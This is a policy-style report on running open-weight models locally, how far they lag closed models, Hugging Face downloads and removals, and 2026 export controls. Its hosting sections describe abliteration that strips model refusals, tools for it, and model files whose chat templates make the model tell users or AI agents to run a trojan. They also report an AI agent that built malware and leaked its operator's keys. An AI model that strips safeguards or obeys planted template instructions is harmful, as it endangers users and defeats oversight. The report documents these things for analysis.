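Storing about one bit per weight may not shrink Kimi K3 enough. The smallest such version from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, takes up 594 GB, according to *Kimi-K3-REAP640-IQ1_S-GGUF*, the page for a pruned version made from it. The pruned version's maker cut the file to 441 GB by deleting the 256 experts in each layer that English text and programming used least. The pruned model could still solve real programming tasks, but its maker deliberately sacrificed Chinese and Japanese. Featherless,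 which sells access to hosted models, lists a compressed version at 466 GB. It warns that one-bit versions are so much worse at writing code and using tools that Kimi K3's published test scores no longer apply to them. It says the smallest version that still behaves like the original is 861 GB.

A company called Pipe Network went further and deleted 80% of the experts. The reduced model took up about 350 GB and fitted on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory and the older M3 Ultra chip, but it generated only about 0.16 tokens a second, according to the Taiwanese technology site 電腦王阿達. Kimi K3 always writes out some reasoning before it answers. Its first reply in Hyperstack's test was 135 tokens long, 109 of them reasoning, and would take about 14 minutes at Pipe Network's speed.

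The software probably caused this low speed. The pruned model fitted in memory, so memory bandwidth can't explain it. Another hobbyist took a quantised version with all its experts, split it between two 512 GB Macs, with 491 GB on each, and measured 5.7 tokens a second, according to *Kimi K3 Alis MLX Dynamic*. Programmers have also run Kimi K3 with all its experts on a laptop with 64 GB of memory, by fetching the experts chosen for each token from the drive. It produced one token about every three seconds, twice as fast as the pruned version on the much larger Mac.

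The most drastic version keeps 160 of the 896 experts at 2 bits and takes up 181 GB. mlx-community warns that it has lost much of its factual knowledge and is no longer a general-purpose model. People who run versions like this at home may be using a far weaker model than the one Moonshot tested.

Tiny Corp sells a $30,000 machine for running Kimi K3 at home. Its four graphics cards have 128 GB of memory between them, and the rest of the model stays on 16 solid-state drives that the cards can read directly. The company claims the machine generates 40 tokens a second. No outsider has tested this, but TechRadar's *Tiny's new AI workstation is anything but* checks the arithmetic.

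The drives can deliver 238.4 GB a second. If all 55 GB for each token came from them, the machine would generate about 4 tokens a second. At 40 tokens a second, the drives can supply only 6 GB per token, so the other 49 GB would already have to be in the cards' memory, which can hold only about 8% of the model.

This is more plausible than it sounds, because about half of the active weights are the same for every token and could stay on the cards permanently. Keeping the other half there would depend on the router repeatedly picking the same experts. Tiny Corp has not published its method, but it may also have compressed the model further or used speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all together. If Moonshot did keep the constantly used weights at 16 bits, the cards would have to read about 110 GB of them for every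 token, or 4.4 TB a second at the claimed speed, but their combined bandwidth is 2.56 TB a second. In that case, the published file could not reach 40 tokens a second by generating one token at a time.

Downloading the model is easier than running it. The 1.56 TB file takes about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits a second, or about three and a half hours at one gigabit a second. Few laptops have that much free space, but a 2 TB drive would hold it. An internet provider's monthly data limit might be a bigger obstacle.

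### Kimi K3 on rented servers

The day after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Hyperstack ran the full model on 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips in four servers, which together cost $64 an hour to rent. Preparing the servers took about 8 minutes, downloading the model took 32 minutes, and starting it took 11. Anyone following the same steps would have a private copy in under an hour for about $55.

Hyperstack could not have run Kimi K3 on fewer than 32 H100s, and adding more would not have helped. Its software splits every layer evenly among the chips, so the number of chips must divide both the model's 96 attention heads, which relate each token to earlier ones, and the 7,168 numbers that represent each token inside the network. The largest number that divides both is 32. Sixteen also divides both, but sixteen H100s, with 80 GB each, don't have enough memory to hold the model.

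The copy generated 5.8 tokens a second for one user, about as fast as the two Macs running their compressed version. The servers had to exchange results over an ordinary network in every layer, and H100s have no hardware for calculating directly in the 4-bit format. vLLM is a widely used program for running models on servers, and its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports much higher speeds on 16 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips with very fast connections: 118 tokens a second for one user, or 370 with speculative decoding.

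Running a private copy for one person is very expensive. At 5.8 tokens a second, Hyperstack's servers generate about 21,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of roughly $3,000 per million. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens for its hosted version, according to its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026).

Most of the difference comes from serving many users at once, which lets the server use each read of the weights for many tokens. If the router chose experts at random, 128 tokens would need about 90% of the experts. The server would read around 1.4 TB, or 11 GB per token, a fifth of the minimum for a lone user. This is one reason Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more closely connected chips. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* puts the cost at about $0.10 per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 chips, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. That cost may include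 prompt tokens, which are much cheaper to process, so it can't be compared directly with Moonshot's price for output.

Companies other than Moonshot can offer the same service. Umans, a small hosting company, used the public download to serve Kimi K3 to customers on the day of its release, without an agreement with Moonshot or advance notice (Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*). Customers who can't or won't deal with a Chinese company can therefore use a host in another country. Moonshot has since released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which vLLM also supported from the first day.

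NTIA expected people to run the largest models mostly in commercial data centres, where governments have more leverage, and this has largely been true of Kimi K3. Anyone can own a copy, but nearly everyone who wants to use it at a comfortable speed has to use chips owned by someone else.

### Models that fit at home

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B is a dense model with 27 billion parameters. With 4-bit weights it takes up about 17 GB, which downloads in 23 minutes at 100 megabits a second and fits in the memory of a good gaming card. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory and reads 1.8 TB a second, so it could in theory run the model at about 105 tokens a second.

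Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* reported less impressive results. llama.cpp could load Qwen on the RTX 5090 with the 262,000-token context the model supports, but with very long prompts, the first word of the answer took about 30 minutes to appear. The testers suspected a bug because the older RTX 3090 did not have this problem.

They then tried two programs designed for data centres. vLLM needed so much memory that it left room for only 32,000 tokens of context, and wrote 20 tokens a second. SGLang was almost three times as fast and allowed 37,740 tokens of context. This is plenty for a conversation or a long essay, but a programming agent that reads dozens of files can use it up quickly.

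With a second RTX 5090, the full context fitted in memory and vLLM generated 70–80 tokens a second. The speed rose to 100–110 when the testers turned on multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding built into Qwen. A computer with both cards would cost over $13,000. Owners of an older 24 GB card could get about 112,000 tokens of context by storing the keys and values at 8 bits, but they needed a second card to run the display.

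Much larger models are usable at home if the computer has to read only a small share of their weights for each token. In March 2025 Dave Lee, a YouTube reviewer, ran the full DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, which then cost about $10,000. The model took up 404 GB and generated 17–18 tokens a second, as fast as most people can read, while the computer drew less than 200 watts (MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M3 Ultra Runs Massive DeepSeek R1 AI Model Locally*). R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so the Mac read about 22 GB per token rather than all 404 GB.

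People have also combined several Macs. In December 2025, the reviewer Jeff Geerling ran Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, on four Macs at roughly 28 tokens a second, according to Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra*.

Far cheaper machines can now run models of R1's size, though slowly. On 24 October 2026 the programmer Niko Veit announced that his program Strata could run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has about 763 billion parameters, on a computer with 64 GB of main memory. ASCII.jp (2026) reports that the test machine also had a graphics card with 12 GB of memory and generated 4–6 tokens a second. The model averaged 2 bits per weight and was a 257 GB download, over three times the machine's combined memory. Strata left part of the model on the drive and fetched weights as needed.

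At that speed, a 300-word answer takes about a minute and a half. A long document or a long chain of reasoning could take hours. This is too slow for most work, but it might be fast enough for someone who wants a few private answers and can leave the machine running overnight.

Researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria developed the compression method. The makers of the 2-bit version report that it matched the original's average score on three tests of mathematics, science and programming. If this holds more widely, it is a big improvement on the methods of 2022, which usually made models noticeably worse even at 3 bits. But the claim comes from the file's makers, and three short tests may not reveal problems that appear in long conversations.

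### Prices and the memory shortage

Graphics cards, Macs and data centres all need memory chips, and a shortage of these chips in 2026 made home machines for large models much more expensive.

| Machine (2026) | Memory available to the model | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | About $5,000; a near-identical Dell later cost $10,000 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | About $12,300 |
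| Desktop with two RTX 5090 cards | 64 GB on the cards | Over $13,000 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | From $22,299 |
| Tiny Corp's machine | 128 GB on the cards, plus 16 TB of drives | $30,000 |
| Nvidia DGX Station | 748 GB | Almost $91,100 |

The cheapest Mac with 512 GB cost more than twice as much as in 2025. The new one has a better chip, so the shortage doesn't account for the whole increase. The shortage's effect is clearer for the Dell machine, and Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* reports that prices for that type of computer rose during testing. Lenovo stopped taking orders for its version, and buyers of the Mac had to wait 13 to 15 weeks. Tom's Hardware expected prices to keep rising.

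Tiny Corp's machine, counting its drives, is the only one in the table that can hold Kimi K3 as Moonshot published it. AMD plans a workstation for 2027 with up to 2.6 TB of memory, enough to hold the model, but TechRadar cites industry estimates that a complete system will cost about $150,000.

Good software can make up for some of this. Tom's Hardware ran GLM 5.3 Flash, another large open-weight model, on the 256 GB Mac with llama.cpp and then with a program better suited to Apple's chips. The second program generated text about three times as fast. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the Mac took 10 to 25 minutes to process the longest prompts, while two of the Dell machines together took less than five. Buyers therefore can't tell from memory and bandwidth alone how well a computer will run a particular model.

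Few people would buy such a machine to save money. The $30,000 price of Tiny Corp's computer would buy two billion tokens of output from Moonshot's hosted service. Running nonstop, the computer would take 19 months to produce as many at the claimed 40 tokens a second, and almost 16 years at 4. Including Moonshot's charges for reading prompts would shorten the time to break even, and including the owner's electricity bill would lengthen it. Owners mainly gain privacy and the certainty that nobody can withdraw the model.

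Between 2023 and 2026 hobbyists learned to run ever larger models on the same hardware, but in 2026 the hardware became more expensive. So far the first trend has been stronger. In 2023 a computer with 64 GB of memory could just about run the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. In 2026 a computer with the same amount of memory, a graphics card and a fast drive could run a model over ten times as large.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

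The capability lag depends on which open-weight models are compared with the best closed ones, and on the tests. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag for people with a single RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. It counted only models that fitted entirely on the card at 4 bits with a context of 8,000 tokens, which limited them to about 40 billion parameters. On most tests, the best of these models matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. In LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, the lag was about a year.

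The limit on context matters because models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens before they finish. Epoch calculates that the keys and values for that many tokens would take up about 15 GB. That would reduce the largest model that fits to around 25 billion parameters and lengthen the lag. Epoch does not seem to have repeated the estimate for 2026 cards and models.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the data. Its rule was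 lenient towards open-weight models, counting one as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright raised the average lag to six months. A similar Epoch study of January 2023 to October 2025 found an average lag of three months.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a longer lag for cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. According to its *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

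*How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis from 2026, uses 17 tests and a simpler method. It measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score, such as 60%, and an open-weight model reaching the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached several of its scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. By this measure, the lag was shortest when R1 appeared and has grown since.

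| What was compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models for one gaming card, three standard measures (Epoch AI) | To August 2025 | 6.3–7.4 months |
| Models for one gaming card, human preferences (Epoch AI) | To August 2025 | 12.4 months |
| All open-weight models, many tests combined (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| All open-weight models, cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
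| All open-weight models, tests with public questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| All open-weight models, tests with private questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 8–10 months |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, has also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. In results quoted by a commenter on *How far behind are open models?*, the model scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, compared with 63% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to the discussion that followed, a score in that range would put DeepSeek V4 Pro about five months behind the first closed models to reach it, though the center's test conditions differed from the official ones.

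### Why tests may understate the lag

The difference between scores on public and private questions is the best evidence that ordinary tests overstate the ability of open-weight models. If the questions are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can keep adjusting the model until its score improves. Closed developers can do this too, but the results suggest open-weight developers do it more. Epoch thinks its four-month figure may be too low for this reason.

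Private tests may have a milder version of the same problem. Developers train models on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and test writers prefer such tasks too. Closed developers probably have more business customers, and so get more feedback about ordinary work that is hard to score. Moonshot's own account of Kimi K3 fits this. The company reports scores of 88.3% for Kimi K3 and 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a model operates a computer through typed commands. But it acknowledges "a noticeable gap in user experience" between Kimi K3 and the best closed models.

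The estimates also leave out models that only their developers can test. Closed developers sometimes withhold their strongest model for safety or commercial reasons, so the gap between the best closed and open-weight models may be larger than any public comparison can show. The unreleased model matters most to a government that wants time to prepare for a dangerous ability.

Some errors would instead make the lag on private tests look too long, so the real figure could be somewhat less than 8–10 months. Testers often run Chinese models on outside hosts to keep the questions away from the developers, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and has access to most of its problems, which could have raised the scores of OpenAI's models.

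The estimates for open-weight models in general don't describe what people can do at home. Testers normally run a model as its developer published it, on a server with room for a long context. A home user may have a copy with 2 bits per weight, a fifth of the experts or a context too short for the task. The estimate for a single gaming card is closer to most people's situation, but it is over a year old and relies mainly on scores from uncompressed models. A well-funded company or government can rent the chips for Kimi K3 in an afternoon, so the general estimates apply to them.

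## Hosting platforms, downloads and removals, 2022–2026

Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models, hosted over 3 million public models by the end of November 2026. Its records are therefore the best evidence of how far these models have spread, and its staff are in the best position to remove one. Since 2025 its users have downloaded more Chinese models than American ones, although download counts don't show how many people use either. Hugging Face has taken down some harmful models but left many similar ones online.

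### Counting downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models from November 2023 to March 2026. Mistral's models had the most downloads at first, then Meta's Llama models did. Chinese models passed American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million, nearly twice as many as Llama.

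Developers also increasingly built on Chinese models, which were the starting point for 10% of new derivative models in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports that a South Korean think tank found a similar change in that country. South Korean accounts published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, of which 49.3% were built on Chinese models and 35.9% on American ones. In 2023 the shares were 1.2% and 79.5%.

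China also leads in other counts, but their figures are hard to compare. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* gives download shares from a Stanford study, and DonanımHaber's Turkish news article *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi* gives download shares from Hugging Face's spring 2026 report.

| What was counted | Period | Chinese models | American models |
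|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023–March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Share of all downloads (Stanford, in The Decoder) | August 2024–August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Share of language-model downloads (Hugging Face, in DonanımHaber) | February 2025–February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |

The Stanford shares add up to a third of all downloads, so the rest must belong to other countries or to uploaders with no known country. Totals differ even more, with DonanımHaber putting downloads of Chinese models at over 10 billion, almost nine times Lambert and Brand's figure. Lambert and Brand left out many kinds of model, such as image generators, and filtered out suspicious spikes in the older data. This filtering is probably why their regional totals come to 2.04 billion, when the raw count for their 1,500 models was over 3 billion.

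Counts of derivative models vary too. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team claimed more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Hugging Face's report of 30 November put the number at just over 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions of a derivative. Some counts, such as Lambert and Brand's, exclude copies that were only converted for home computers.

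### What a download count misses

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files from its servers. A software company's automated tests might fetch the same small model hundreds of times a day without anyone reading its output. Another company might download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Hugging Face doesn't count copies that people share by portable drive or torrent.

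Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese companies combined. Qwen's lead therefore reflects the popularity of models that run on cheap hardware and is weak evidence about who uses the most capable models.

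People can also inflate download counts. In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported suspicions that its creators had faked the numbers to make the copy look trustworthy.

### Use on OpenRouter and in science

OpenRouter, which passes programmers' requests to models hosted by many companies, measures use by tokens processed. Lambert and Brand obtained its figures for the ten most-used open-weight models each month. Chinese models' share of these tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero over the last year of that period, which means only that no Llama model was still in the top ten. DeepSeek and Xiaomi led in January 2026, ahead of Qwen, perhaps because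 people run Qwen's small models on their own machines.

By the summer of 2026, the six most popular models of any kind on OpenRouter came from Chinese organisations, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. OpenRouter's rankings probably overstate the Chinese lead, because the service attracts customers who compare prices, and many large companies buy access to Claude or GPT directly. The rankings also exclude people who run models at home. 龙 cites a broader figure from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, where open-weight models handled almost a third of AI requests in June 2026.

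Scientists leave better records because they usually name the models they use. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles with software trained to recognise when researchers had used a model in a study, not just mentioned it or used it to edit the text. Dunivin found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that had used one, and focused on those that used only one family of models, because a paper that compares many families shows little about which one its authors prefer. OpenAI's GPT family's share of these single-family papers fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, while the share using open-weight models reached 44.0%.

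Dunivin then estimated how the choice varied with the location of the first and last authors, after adjusting for subject and date.

| Authors | Chinese open-weight models, 2023 | Chinese open-weight models, 2026 | Other open-weight models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No visible link to China | 0.3% | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Chinese scientists don't use Llama and Mistral more than other scientists do, as they should if they simply valued openness more. OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusal to serve China may be part of the reason they choose Qwen, but price, its performance in Chinese and local technical support could matter just as much, and Dunivin can't separate these causes. Dunivin could also find an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen, compared with 77.1% of papers overall, so the real split by country could be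 quite different.

### How one release becomes many files

A developer normally publishes a model as one set of files. Volunteers soon convert it to GGUF and other formats for home computers, often in several sizes. Others fine-tune the model, merge it with another or remove its safeguards, and volunteers compress those versions too. If ten people fine-tune a model and somebody converts each result to eight sizes, one release has produced 90 more versions.

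In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) traced this process for models modified to remove their safeguards. The best-known method, abliteration, identifies the pattern of internal activity that appears when a model is about to refuse a request, then suppresses it. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people published 3,471 of these modified models on Hugging Face. Others made 8,164 compressed copies, an average of about 2.4 per modified model.

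Most of the makers (61%) published only one such model, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The largest, mradermacher, takes requests from the public. An account called huihui-ai published 192 originals, and other people made about 1,800 copies of them. Heretic, an automatic tool released in late 2025, made new originals much easier to produce. People published about 89 a month before its release and about 338 a month afterwards. These figures are approximate, because 10a Labs had GPT-5 sort the search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgements.

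Licence terms can disappear at any of these steps. Each uploader writes a new page for the model and may leave the licence field blank. Chae and colleagues found that 15% of the 500 most-downloaded models stated no licence, and about a quarter had no specific section on safety. More popular models were no better documented. The study did not follow terms from an original to its copies, so it doesn't measure how often they get lost. But 10a Labs could not identify the original model behind 777 of the 12,360 uncensoring-related pages it found, and a user who doesn't know the original model can't look up its terms.

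Some terms are missing even from the original release. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the models' pages nor their licences mention it. American courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a user had no clear chance to see, so a missing notice weakens the developer's legal position. DeepSeek's smaller R1 models come with two licences, the MIT licence and that of the Qwen or Llama model they were built on, and anyone who copies them has to keep track of both. If someone removes a model's safeguards, the developer's safety tests no longer describe it, even if the copy keeps all the documentation.

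### Hugging Face and ModelScope in China

China blocks Hugging Face, which the company called "regrettable" in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. The block makes the site less convenient for Chinese programmers but does little to keep them from its models. People in China can download many of the same models from ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, or from mirror sites that pass on Hugging Face's files. They can switch Hugging Face's own download software to a mirror by changing one setting. Chinese companies still publish their models on Hugging Face to reach foreign users.

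Hugging Face's figures therefore probably understate Chinese use of open-weight models. Removals also have limited reach, because Hugging Face can't delete files from ModelScope or from mirrors that have stored their own copies.

### Rules and removals

Hugging Face's removal of GPT-4chan in 2022 was one of its first to be widely discussed. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher, had fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-J on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He used it to run a chatbot that posted over 30,000 messages there, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face. The company restricted downloads and soon disabled them, but copies remained available elsewhere, including on the Internet Archive.

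Hugging Face's later decisions were inconsistent. It removed several models that imitated the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. One of its founders objected that one of them was made for political purposes, which the underlying software's terms prohibited. 404 Media found that the site still hosted models that did the same with President Biden's voice.

The clearest case of people restoring banned models involves image generators. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing these models, banned those that recreate real people, which users had often used to make pornography without the subjects' consent. An organised group of users then uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. In July 2025 the news site Transformer gave Hugging Face a list of the models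 it had written about, and the company removed only some of them (Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*).

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October 2026 the company took down a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that a user called Audnai had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Audnai still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which Audnai said refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other users were openly advertising models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

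In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled abliterated, uncensored or heretic. Most of these probably don't break the policy, because removing a model's refusals is different from designing it for attacks. But if moderators judge a model's purpose from its name and description, an uploader could easily evade the rule by publishing the same weights under a duller name.

Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in a separate test with its safeguards removed, complied with every harmful request. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, says most demand for such models comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that they help defenders investigate flaws but thinks Hugging Face should reconsider offering them to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor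 of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits justify the risk (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*).

### Malicious model files

Models from unknown accounts can also harm the people who download them. Some older file formats for weights can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. GGUF was not designed to hold such code, so attackers have found other places to hide it.

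In November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, explains that two of them had a Windows program attached after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. The attacker had also changed the chat template, which is text in the file used to format the user's messages for the model, by adding an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the hidden program.

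The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam, but only if the user copied and ran the command, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). The other three models tried to make AI agents download and run a script, which removes the need to fool a person. Hugging Face disabled all five, though Faisal reported that one copy was still available from Ollama, a program and library that lets people install models with a single command.

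Five models in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but the scan could find only the tricks its author knew to look for. A malicious model can also attract a lot of attention if it imitates a famous one. Whoever uploaded the fake OpenAI model in May 2026 copied the real model's description and told users to run a script, which installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Investigators found six more pages with a similar script that month.

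Attackers have started to automate the publishing of malicious models. On 24 November 2026 an AI agent published a fake Llama model that contained a program for stealing login details. The agent tested it on its own machine and leaked its operator's keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 related pages that day, and investigators found no sign of a real victim.

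Hugging Face has scanned files since 2021 and verified large companies' accounts since 2022, according to OODA Loop. Users can reduce the risk by downloading from the developer's verified account and refusing to run scripts that come with a model. But CERT/CC, an American centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, described a fault in which a malicious page could leave code on the user's disk even after the user declined to trust it. Another program might run that code later.

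Removal works better against malicious files than against uncensored models because almost nobody wants to keep copies of malicious files, though the attackers themselves sometimes do. In January 2026, after a page that spread Android malware was removed, the same code reappeared on Hugging Face under a new name, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware*.

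### Nvidia's purchase

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep models easy to download, because people need chips to run them. A few weeks earlier, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had signed a public letter defending open weights.

MindStudio, a software company, argues in a blog post that Hugging Face could gradually lose its neutrality without banning anything. Nvidia might, for example, give more prominence to models that run best on its chips, which would hurt users of AMD or Apple hardware. The US government may also gain influence over the site, since Nvidia needs its permission to sell advanced chips to China and has more to lose from a dispute than Hugging Face had alone. These are only possibilities so far. Hugging Face was already an American company subject to US courts, and nothing published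 links the October removal of GLM-5.3 to the purchase.

Some users responded by promoting ways to share models without a central site. 0dev's *Torrenting and P2P networks emerge as legal, decentralized alternatives* mentions two torrent sites for model weights, HuggingBay and Llama Garden. AI-Radar describes Noema Atlas, a program that lets users download models from one another, including ones that Hugging Face has removed. Neither article gives usage figures. A torrent works only while somebody keeps sharing a complete copy, which is much more likely for a popular 5 GB model than for an obscure 1.5 TB one.

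### Does removal reduce use?

10a Labs concludes that removing an original uncensored model hardly reduces the supply, because copies remain on other accounts and sites. Its example is Triangle104, an account with 936 compressed models that disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. They say copies of its models persist elsewhere but don't report how many of the 936 they found. Heretic strengthens the argument that removal is futile, since anyone with suitable hardware can use it to uncensor the developer's official model.

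Other findings in the same study suggest that removal could still affect casual users. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use uncensored models, a quarter of them explicitly malicious. The projects' instructions mention Ollama 43% of the time and direct downloads from Hugging Face only 14% of the time. The Dolphin family of models powers 30% of the projects, mainly because it is available through Ollama. The number of new projects began to rise quickly in mid-2025, as Ollama matured and several months before Heretic increased the supply of models. This timing suggests that programmers use whatever is easiest to install, though it could be a coincidence, since the models were also improving.

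If so, removing a model from Ollama and from the few accounts that make most of the compressed copies would do more than removing the original. British website blocks likewise had little effect on piracy until they covered many sites at once. The effect on other users would depend on the account. Uncensored models make up about 80% of mradermacher's output. For RichardErkhov, another of the three largest copiers, they make up 6% of more than 26,000 models, so deleting that whole account would mostly remove ordinary ones.

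Removal probably also works better for very large models. Someone with a gaming graphics card can strip the safeguards from a model with 8 billion parameters in an evening, but doing the same to GLM-5.3 takes expensive servers, and fewer people will store and share the result. The larger models are also the most likely to help with a serious cyberattack, and a criminal group with money could still rent the servers.

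No published study appears to have tracked how many removed models return and how many people download them afterwards. Researchers could start with a list of removals and search other sites for identical files, using a digital fingerprint computed from each file's contents. They would need another method to find recompressed copies, because any change to a file changes its fingerprint. To measure the effect on casual use, they would also need to compare weekly downloads of each model and its copies, before and after removal, with those of similar models that stayed online. Hugging Face has much of this data for its own site.

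## Export orders, procurement rules and chip controls, 2026

In 2026, US and Chinese officials were deciding which models and chips could cross their borders. In June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. In October China proposed to license exports of its most advanced models, and in November the United States began to restrict the overseas data centres where some Chinese companies train their models. None of these measures required anyone to delete a model they had already downloaded.

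| Date (2026) | Measure | What it acts on | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | US licences, case by case, for sales of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China | Hardware | Final rule |
| 27 February | US order to federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Government users | A court blocked parts of it in March |
| 12 June | US licence requirement for foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A hosted service | Partly reversed by 1 July |
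| 16 October | China's Announcement 48 on exports of AI technology | Transfers of weights and code | Registration in force, the rest still a proposal |
| 19 November | US rule on remote access to chips | Hardware that Chinese companies rent abroad | In force; existing services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence |

### Chips and government users

In January the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of H200-class chips to China case by case. Exporters had to meet nine conditions, according to National Law Review. One was a cap tied to shipments in the United States. Another required cloud companies that received the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. The department was trying to control model weights through the chips used to train them, but it has to rely on the cloud companies to keep their promise because American officials can't easily check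 what leaves a data centre in China.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A month later a federal court blocked parts of these actions while the case continued. Governments had used the same kind of power, over their own computers and purchases, against DeepSeek in 2025. This power works equally well against an American company, but it leaves everyone outside the government free to use the company's models.

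### The June order to Anthropic

In its letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further, telling Anthropic to obtain export licences before giving any foreigner, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. The department never published the letter, which reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules about foreign military and intelligence users. The department exempted "certain trusted partners" in a second letter on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions that month.

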